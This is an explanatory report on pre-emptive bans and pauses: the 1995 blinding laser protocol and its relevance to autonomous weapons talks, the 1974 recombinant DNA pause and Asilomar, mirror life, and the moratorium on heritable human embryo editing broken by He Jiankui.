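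The same article bans transfers to anyone, a provision Austria secured by warning that members might otherwise supply countries outside the treaty. It does not ban production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four replied that it would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned production despite the same problem. Under the laser treaty, a state can legally build and store blinding lasers as long as it does not use or transfer them.

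Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. An earlier draft had banned using any laser to blind people. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that the potential victims mattered more than the potential war criminals, but the final text puts the duty on governments instead of soldiers.

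Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. This exemption and the words "unenhanced vision" together create the protocol's largest gap. Doswald-Beck argued that blinding a soldier through binoculars is deliberate and direct, so the exemption cannot cover it. Arkin read the text as protecting only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the protocol's purpose better, but a government that wanted such a weapon could use Arkin's to defend it.

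Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200, the level at which a person must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 200. An eye specialist, Professor Marshall, told delegates that this was the wrong scale. It measures blur, which suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a number so that they could identify violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The test also uses both eyes together, so a soldier blinded in one eye who keeps good vision in the other falls outside the definition.

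Armies kept most of the lasers they already relied on. Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack electronic sensors remain legal. Dazzlers, which are meant to overwhelm vision temporarily, are also legal, although a beam that dazzles at long range can blind someone closer. Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes but appeared to be converting others into dazzlers.

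The protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints. Austria proposed that members at least consult each other about problems, but delegates ran out of time to discuss the idea.

### The record since 1995

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 111 parties in March 2025, out of 128 members of the parent convention. China joined in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States only in 2009, according to *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Iran and North Korea belong to neither the protocol nor the convention.

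Twenty years after the ban, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper written with a Harvard law clinic, stated that no one had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production seems too strong, since Norinco had offered a blinding laser for sale.

Alleged cases of hostile laser use are hard to classify. In April 1997 an American naval officer and a Canadian pilot reported lasting eye injuries after flying over a Russian merchant ship near Seattle. The Pentagon accepted that a laser could have caused the American's injury but could not trace the laser to the ship. In 2003 American officials said someone in North Korea had aimed a laser at two US helicopters near the border, and some press reports identified it as a ZM-87. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of causing minor eye injuries to American aircrew,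 and in 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coastguard laser had temporarily blinded sailors. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. None of these incidents happened in a war, and nobody has shown that any of them involved a weapon designed to blind permanently.

Members appear to be complying and none has left, although no one inspects. It is harder to tell whether armies would have used blinding lasers without the protocol.

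### Why armies gave the weapon up

The simplest explanation is that blinding lasers were not very useful. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this type without fully fielding one. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and an operator could not easily tell whether it had hit anyone. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, its spokesman said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else (The Spokesman-Review, *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*). No participant in the ICRC's expert meetings had argued that such weapons were militarily essential.

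Armies also had substitutes for blinding lasers. In large battles, long-range guided weapons could destroy the tanks and gun crews that the lasers were meant to hinder. In peacekeeping, where commanders wanted something short of lethal force, dazzlers seemed to offer much of the same benefit.

Yet the weapon had been funded for years despite looking unpromising, and the Army signed a production contract five weeks before the cancellation. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, John Gresham, an Army official responsible for such equipment, gave a different reason for the programme's end: the "public stigma" of laser weapons. A manager might prefer to blame the public rather than admit that the product was poor, but the Pentagon's spokesman also had reasons to play down a weapon the Pentagon was cancelling. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, gave both explanations, saying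 that blinding was "something that many people were uncomfortable with" and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

Before 1995, revulsion alone had not been enough to secure a ban. American military lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding soldiers with lasers was legal, and few governments had objected. Revulsion became much more effective after Human Rights Watch published the names of the laser programmes and Congress started asking about them.

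Fear for one's own troops is harder to assess because it pushed states both toward a ban and toward lasers of their own. Soldiers especially dread blindness, according to a military psychologist's work for the ICRC, reported by Inter Press Service. The US Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could permanently blind its men, but it responded by seeking a laser weapon of its own. The ICRC's experts countered that the weapons would be light and eventually about as cheap as a rifle, so rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Norinco's appearance at the arms fairs made that prediction believable, and a ban began to look like better protection than a matching weapon.

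The narrow text made agreement easier for everyone, since no army had to give up its rangefinders. It does not explain the cancellation of the LCMS, which the Pentagon could have defended as an anti-optics device. The United States could probably accept a ban mainly because the weapons had low military value. The publicity, the Chinese sales effort and the date of the conference better explain why it did so in 1995.

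Pre-emptive bans are generally difficult to time. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded in the short interval when the weapon was real enough to worry about but nobody yet depended on it. In 1986, most governments would not negotiate about a weapon they did not believe was real. A few years after 1995, the US Army might have had 2,500 lasers, trained units and a contractor with a production line to protect.

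### A precedent for autonomous weapons

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a pre-emptive ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (Ethik und Militär, 2014) describes the campaign as modelled on those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

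Human Rights Watch made the most detailed comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. In both cases, critics feared that the weapons would spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and disagreed about whether existing law already covered them. They could also appeal to the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. The strongest parallel concerns dual use. In 1995 governments worried that a ban would hold back useful lasers, but military targeting systems and laser eye surgery both developed without difficulty afterwards. Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise not hold back self-driving cars.

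The paper acknowledged two large differences between the cases. Autonomous weapons are a broad class rather than a particular kind of weapon, and they might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have changed it much. Human Rights Watch concluded that the second difference made a ban more urgent. That may be right, but the same difference also makes a ban less likely. If the 1995 ban succeeded mainly because blinding lasers had little military value, a similar ban on a weapon that could transform warfare is unlikely.

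Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, objected to the paper within weeks. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) wrote that new regulation was needed but that the earlier paper had failed to address crucial distinctions between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. In a longer article the same year, she argued that armies were already using autonomous weapons, in which case a ban would come too late to be pre-emptive.

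Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer reached a similar conclusion about the campaign's strategy in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), which compared it with the campaigns on blinding lasers and landmines. They argued that the organisers had copied methods that suited those weapons, but that autonomy is a function engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, so there is no single object to prohibit or to show in campaign material. They recommended a different forum and a rule that requires human control instead of outlawing a category of weapon.

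The forum was a serious obstacle. CCW members first took up the subject in 2013. Under a mandate published by UNODA (2025), a group of government experts met for ten days a year and could adopt its report only by consensus. The group reported to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Early in the conference, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours a treaty.

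The text weakened as the two countries objected. By Thursday evening, delegates were considering replacing "protocol" with "instrument". In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the majority offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the members had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise noted that there was no mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend what legal force the text should have, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

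The laser protocol was adopted under the same consensus rule. In 1995 the only declared opponent changed its mind because its defence department decided it could do without the weapon. In 2026 Russia and the United States had made no such decision, and armies were already using AI to help choose targets. Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Landmine campaigners did so after failing in the CCW and secured the Mine Ban Treaty within two years, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

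## Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended in rules

In 1974, eleven scientists asked their colleagues to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments. The request had no legal force, unlike the treaties that banned biological weapons and blinding lasers. Laboratories kept to the pause for seven months, until a conference replaced it with safety rules. American officials then loosened those rules over several years as the experiments came to seem less dangerous.

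### What scientists could do and what they feared

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species. They used restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences and often leave "sticky" ends that attach to any piece with matching ends. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their chromosome. A researcher could cut open a plasmid, add a piece of DNA from a fly or a human, and put the plasmid back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign DNA every time it divided, which soon gave the researcher enough copies of a single gene to study. If the bacterium could also use the gene, it might make a useful protein such as human insulin.

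A bacterium with frog DNA in it was still more than 99.9 per cent bacterium, as Talbot (1983) pointed out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, so it was nothing like a cross between two species.

Scientists worried mainly about the bacterium they were using, *Escherichia coli*. This standard laboratory species has relatives that live in the human gut and swap DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If an altered strain escaped, its new genes might spread widely. Genes for antibiotic resistance could make infections harder to treat, and DNA from tumour viruses might cause cancer. Nobody had evidence on whether any of this would happen.

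Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already faced these fears about his own work. He planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1971 he asked Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, for his views, and was surprised that Crick had no comment (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

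### Two letters and a pause

In June 1973, after hearing several talks on the new methods, a majority of attendees at a Gordon Research Conference in New Hampshire voted to issue a warning. Singer and Söll (1973), who had chaired the meeting, wrote to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences that researchers might create viruses "of unpredictable nature". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if it thought them necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop the research.

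The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. On 26 July the journal *Science* printed the group's letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
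- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask them to stop this work. Other recombinant DNA research could continue.

The letter set no end date for the deferral, but said it should last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". It also called for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and for scientists from around the world to meet early in 1975.

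The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They were also restricting their own work, since Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had done much to invent the technique and other signatories had unpublished results from it.

European scientists heard about the request before it appeared. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, outlined it at a workshop in Belgium in May and found general agreement. A few days later David Baltimore did the same at a meeting in New York State. Two members of the European Molecular Biology Organization's council who were there promptly urged the organisation to consider safety rules and special laboratories.

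Many scientists protested when the letter came out, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed".

### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide whether the pause should end. Most were molecular biologists, though lawyers and journalists also attended.

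Nobody had measured the hazard in the intervening seven months, so the participants could not end the pause by declaring the experiments safe. They relied on the other half of the exit condition, methods to stop the organisms spreading. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most of the work should proceed behind suitable barriers. Protection would be strict at first, and scientists would adjust it as they learned more.

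The most important new idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Air locks and filters can fail, and people make mistakes, but an escaped bacterium that dies in the open is much less dangerous. The participants thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They were relying partly on weakened strains that researchers were still building.

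The conference kept a smaller moratorium within the new rules. It asked scientists to keep deferring experiments with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and any that involved growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

### Matching containment to risk

The NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and spent most of 1975 drafting guidelines. The NIH took comments at a public meeting in February 1976 and announced the guidelines on 23 June.

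The guidelines used two scales. One of them, physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good practice in a hospital laboratory. A P3 laboratory drew air inwards to keep microbes from drifting out, and at P4 scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, a long-domesticated strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers weakened the bacterium or its plasmid further, for example by making the bacterium depend on nutrients scarce in nature. They had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required confirmation from animal tests.

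Every permitted experiment needed a level on both scales, so that one barrier would still work if the other failed. The table gives some combinations for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserted a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA without knowing what they contained. The table draws on Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
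|---|---|---|
| Low-risk bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Most cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 with the higher biological level | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |

The ranking reflects two guesses about danger. DNA from animals closely related to humans seemed more likely to hide a virus that could infect people, or a gene that could affect them, and combinations that already occurred in nature seemed less likely to have unexpected effects.

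Researchers could also lower the required containment by one step on either scale if they purified a fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it had no harmful genes. But the strictest rules came close to a ban in practice. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so shotgun work with most primate DNA was possible only in the few P4 laboratories.

The guidelines forbade six kinds of experiment outright, because an accident would be too serious even if it was unlikely:

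- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from certain cancer-causing viruses
- deliberately cloning genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they were not known to acquire naturally, if it could undermine treatment in people, animals or crops
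- growing more than 10 litres of organisms known to make harmful products.

The committee could make exceptions to the volume limit for work of direct benefit to society. Britain wrote its own rules in the same period and did not prohibit any experiments by name. Its requirements for the lower physical containment levels were somewhat stricter than the American ones.

The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and describe their precautions, and the scientists who reviewed grant applications also checked the safety plans. Each institution needed a biohazard committee. Other federal agencies adopted the rules for research they funded, but the rules still didn't cover private companies.

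### How the rules loosened

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This removed much of the original worry that a gut bacterium would pick up dangerous new abilities. Biologists had also just discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom give a bacterium a working protein.

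The NIH proposed weaker rules, held a hearing, took written comments from 170 people and organisations, and issued a revision on 22 December 1978. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, and the NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. The rules then changed about every three months, mostly towards exemption.

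The best-known test of the hazard used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily. Wallace Rowe, a member of the NIH committee, and his colleague Malcolm Martin led a team that put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice. Some constructs with two linked copies caused infection when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

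The 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer this kind of experiment, since it linked animal virus DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers could run it only because containment rules had replaced the pause, without waiting for anyone to measure the hazard.

The experiment covered only one virus in weakened bacteria, and the team published its results in 1979, after the main revision. The NIH did not finish its formal risk-assessment plan until that September. The early loosening therefore relied more on expert judgement than on tests designed to measure the risks, and many of the experts wanted to use the technique. Later experience supported their judgement. By 1983, as Talbot reported, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard.

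### A city's moratorium and sixteen failed bills

Many residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did not want to leave the decision to the NIH. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the city council called for a moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which lasted about six months. It also appointed a study board whose members included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

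After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead, broadly under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February. Cambridge thereby made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, which the federal government never did. Several other towns and two states passed similar laws. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, later chose Cambridge partly because its rules were already settled.

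Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses. Some of the bills would have extended the guidelines to industry, as a committee of federal agencies had recommended. Members disagreed about many provisions, including whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, and by then scientists were lobbying hard against a law. No bill reached the floor of either chamber.

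Companies nonetheless followed much of the system voluntarily. By 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees with the NIH, and several had asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit, including for the large-scale production of human insulin. They complied because approval reassured investors and neighbours, and because defiance might have revived the bills.

### Why scientists obeyed

The pause was easy to keep partly because few people could break it. In 1974 the technique required enzymes and skills that only a limited number of laboratories had, and their leaders met at the same conferences. If a researcher ignored the letter, its signatories or their friends would soon have been reviewing that researcher's papers and grant applications. In the United States, most of the funding came from the NIH and a few other federal agencies. The letter threatened no penalties, but everyone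 could guess that ignoring it might make it harder to publish or get funding.

The request was also modest, since scientists could continue most of their work and knew that a meeting within months would reconsider the rest. A researcher who disagreed had good reason to wait and argue at Asilomar. If the request had been open-ended, with no meeting planned, sceptics would have had less reason to cooperate and, over time, more reason to suspect that the pause was really a ban.

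Hardly anyone stood to lose money from the pause. At the time of Asilomar the technique had no practical application, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first prominent company to exploit it, until 1976. Compliance weakened once more was at stake. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. They reported destroying the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach was minor, but it suggests that the original pause would have been much harder to keep three years later.

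By the earlier tests, the pause did well on compliance and lasted as long as intended. It also changed what researchers did, because several groups had been planning the deferred experiments. It may not have prevented any harm, since the hazard turned out to be much smaller than feared, but the scientists who called for the pause had no way to know that in 1974. The pause delayed research by a few months, and some years of strict rules followed.

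### Who and what Asilomar left out

Critics have long objected that scientists wrote the rules for themselves. GMWatch (2025), a website opposed to much genetic engineering, says Asilomar enshrined self-regulation by genetic engineers. The participants had a strong interest in resuming work, and ordinary citizens had no vote. But the scientists went public before any accident and before governments had noticed a problem, and they invited the press. The Cambridge board, which had no stake in the research, reached nearly the same conclusions, which is the best evidence that the scientists' conclusions were not merely self-serving.

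The process also became more open, partly because politicians and the public demanded it. At first, the NIH committee included only scientists. It added two lay members in 1976, and from 1978 at least six of its 25 members had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

Asilomar's agenda was also narrow. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained in 1975 that the conference had ignored the wider social and ethical implications of recombinant DNA, including the possibility that it was a step towards engineering humans (reprinted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The public was already interested in these questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, describes "human genetic engineering" as a common topic in the press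 by 1973.

A wider agenda would probably have made agreement impossible. Scientists could agree, at least provisionally, on how to contain bacteria in a laboratory, but technical safeguards such as filters and weakened strains could not settle whether people should alter human heredity. The problems with setting that question aside became clear decades later, when researchers began editing human embryos.

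Cobb points to another gap in the Asilomar discussions, the threat of biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had helped persuade Nixon's advisers to give up such weapons, was not there, and Cobb argues that he would have added to the participants' understanding. The guidelines did forbid work with dangerous pathogens and toxin genes, but to prevent accidents rather than attacks. A fuller discussion might have alerted scientists to the military uses of their technique, though it is unlikely to have stopped the Soviet weapons programme.

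### Mirror bacteria and the return to Asilomar

More than 300 people gathered at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Their discussions included biological weapons, AI and synthetic cells. They produced 27 separate statements, called "entreaties", rather than a single set of rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* lists entreaties on a range of problems in biotechnology. Each needed signatures from at least 30 participants, so an entreaty could have the support of about a tenth of the participants.

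One of them concerned mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and estimates of how soon it might become possible range from 10 to 30 years.

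In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore evade both, spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the signatories had hoped to make mirror cells.

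Mirror organisms seem to offer little benefit. Mirror-image molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that this makes restraint easier to agree on. Germany's official biosafety committee examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 also concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms.

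The campaign's supporters differ on the form the restriction should take. The *Science* article opposed creating mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as quoted in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The 2025 entreaty had a similar condition. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) first described the *Science* article as calling for a ban, then corrected the word to "halt". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wants a moratorium on research that explicitly aims at mirror cells. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported in July 2026 that some people have also suggested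 a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention.

Most of these proposals are moratoria in form, because new evidence could end them, but in practice they are close to a permanent ban. They have no end date, and anyone who wants to proceed must first show that mirror life is safe. The 1974 pause ended with containment rules, but the *Science* paper opposed mirror organisms "even" with engineered containment. There were grounds for being stricter, because an escaped *E. coli* would still face immune systems and natural predators, while a mirror bacterium might not.

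Researchers can gather some evidence without making the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Such results could narrow the disagreement, but tests on separate molecules probably could not prove a whole organism safe.

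Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, held a workshop on mirror life that drew more than 125 people. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the participants focused on how governance, safety and public dialogue might develop alongside the science, rather than whether the work should ever happen. In a commentary published by the University of Kent, the organisers argue for approaching mirror life as a "learning technology".

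No one is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, so complying requires almost no one to give up current work. The harder dispute is over the steps towards one, especially a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures that assemble proteins in a cell, and a mirror version could make mirror-image drugs more cheaply. Some scientists think no one should build one, while others see it as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, argues for setting the limit well before the most dangerous step, because even a small breach of a later limit could be disastrous. But an earlier limit would forbid more useful research and give more laboratories and drug companies a reason to oppose it.

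## Editing human embryos for pregnancy: a moratorium that was broken and survived

The scientists at Asilomar set aside the question of whether anyone should alter human heredity. It stayed mostly theoretical until 2012, when Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues published a way to cut DNA at a chosen point with CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses. By 2015 scientists were urging one another not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui started such pregnancies anyway, announced the result in 2018 and went to prison. No one else is known to have repeated the experiment.

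### Treating a patient and editing an embryo

Doctors already edit genes in patients' somatic cells, which do not give rise to eggs or sperm, so a mistake will probably harm only the patient. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that American regulators approved in 2023, and a custom-made treatment that rewrote one letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby with a potentially fatal disorder.

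To edit an embryo, a laboratory injects the editing tool into an egg during or soon after fertilisation. As the embryo divides, each new cell copies the change, including the cells that will later produce eggs or sperm. A child born from that embryo could therefore pass the edit to descendants, so this is called heritable, or germline, editing. Most proposals for a moratorium do not cover research on edited embryos that are never transferred to a womb.

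Embryo editing is attractive because one injection could correct a gene throughout the body. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions.

The main technical obstacle is checking whether every cell in the embryo was edited correctly. CRISPR may cut the DNA in the wrong place, or the cell may repair the cut badly. Newer methods called base editing and prime editing avoid fully breaking the DNA and should cause fewer errors. But an embryo may still have the intended edit in some cells and a different edit or none in others, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and a good result in those cells does not show that the others are sound. In 2020 the US academies and Britain's Royal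 Society found it "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell before a pregnancy.

Few couples need embryo editing to avoid disease. Most who risk passing on a serious genetic disorder can have a clinic test their embryos and transfer a healthy one. Editing could help where testing can't, when every embryo would be affected, for example because both parents have a disease caused by two faulty copies of the same gene. Researchers who examined 19 disorders estimated in 2019 that fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples whose embryos would all be affected, because of sickle cell disease.

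Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, concluded from the small numbers that germline modification is "only for enhancement", as his slide put it at a 2025 conference in Berkeley. He said that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Editing may not be able to produce them, because intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing. But Berry's talk shows why safety data alone would not settle the argument.

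### Two conditions and no date

In March 2015, amid rumours that a Chinese laboratory had edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals about a week apart. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and colleagues asked researchers to stop modifying human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. Lanphier ran a company developing gene-editing treatments for patients and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body. The group feared that public outcry over edited babies would also damage work on such treatments.

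The appeal in *Science* came from a group that included Doudna and two signatories of the 1974 recombinant DNA letter, David Baltimore and Paul Berg. The group discouraged only clinical use and wanted research to continue.

The narrower version prevailed. In December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, and its organisers set out their position in National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing clinically "unless and until" two conditions held:

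- researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, weighing the risks against the benefits and the alternatives
- there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Any clinical use would also need proper regulation. The organisers judged that no proposed use met these criteria, and they wanted the question revisited regularly. They avoided the word "moratorium" and set no end date.

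The 1974 letter also set two conditions for ending its pause, but meeting either one would have been enough, and scientists could meet both through their own work. The 2015 organisers required both of their conditions to be met, including a societal consensus, which scientists cannot produce by experiment.

Some opponents of germline editing still thought the statement too weak. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian campaign group, complained in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* that it "leaves the door unlocked and open". Other organisations published their own positions, and *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) counted 61 ethics statements in about three years. One of the most influential, a 2017 report by the US academies, accepted that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict criteria. It called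 for continuing public involvement but did not make consensus a condition.

### The experiment in Shenzhen

On 25 November 2018, two days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had worked with couples in which the father had HIV. He tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019.

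The medical case was very weak. Clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father from passing on HIV during fertility treatment. According to the team's own data, one twin kept a working copy of the gene, and neither had the well-studied natural mutation that gives some people resistance to HIV.

The experiment failed both of the summit's conditions and broke Chinese rules. Health ministry standards from 2003 forbade clinics to alter the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, and ethical principles issued the same year barred researchers from implanting embryos used in research. Chinese rules also kept people with HIV from having fertility treatment, so the team had other men take the blood tests in the fathers' place. A court later found that the team had forged its ethical approval and deceived doctors into unknowingly transferring edited embryos.

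The 2003 standards did not make embryo editing a crime, so prosecutors used the general offence of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

Several people outside China had known enough to raise the alarm. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied disapprovingly but remained an adviser for months. Three Stanford academics knew something of the plans. Some argued against the idea, and one urged He Jiankui to get ethical approval. Stanford later cleared all three of misconduct.

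None of them went public, partly because no organisation was responsible for receiving such warnings. Some seem to have assumed that a hospital committee had approved the work, or that private disapproval would be enough. Chinese regulators relied on hospitals to police themselves, and the trial appeared on a public register only after the twins were born. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, called the affair a "failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a confidential way to report such experiments.

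The recombinant DNA pause had been easier to enforce because few laboratories were able to break it. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and widely available, and a small team could hide its use inside ordinary fertility treatment.

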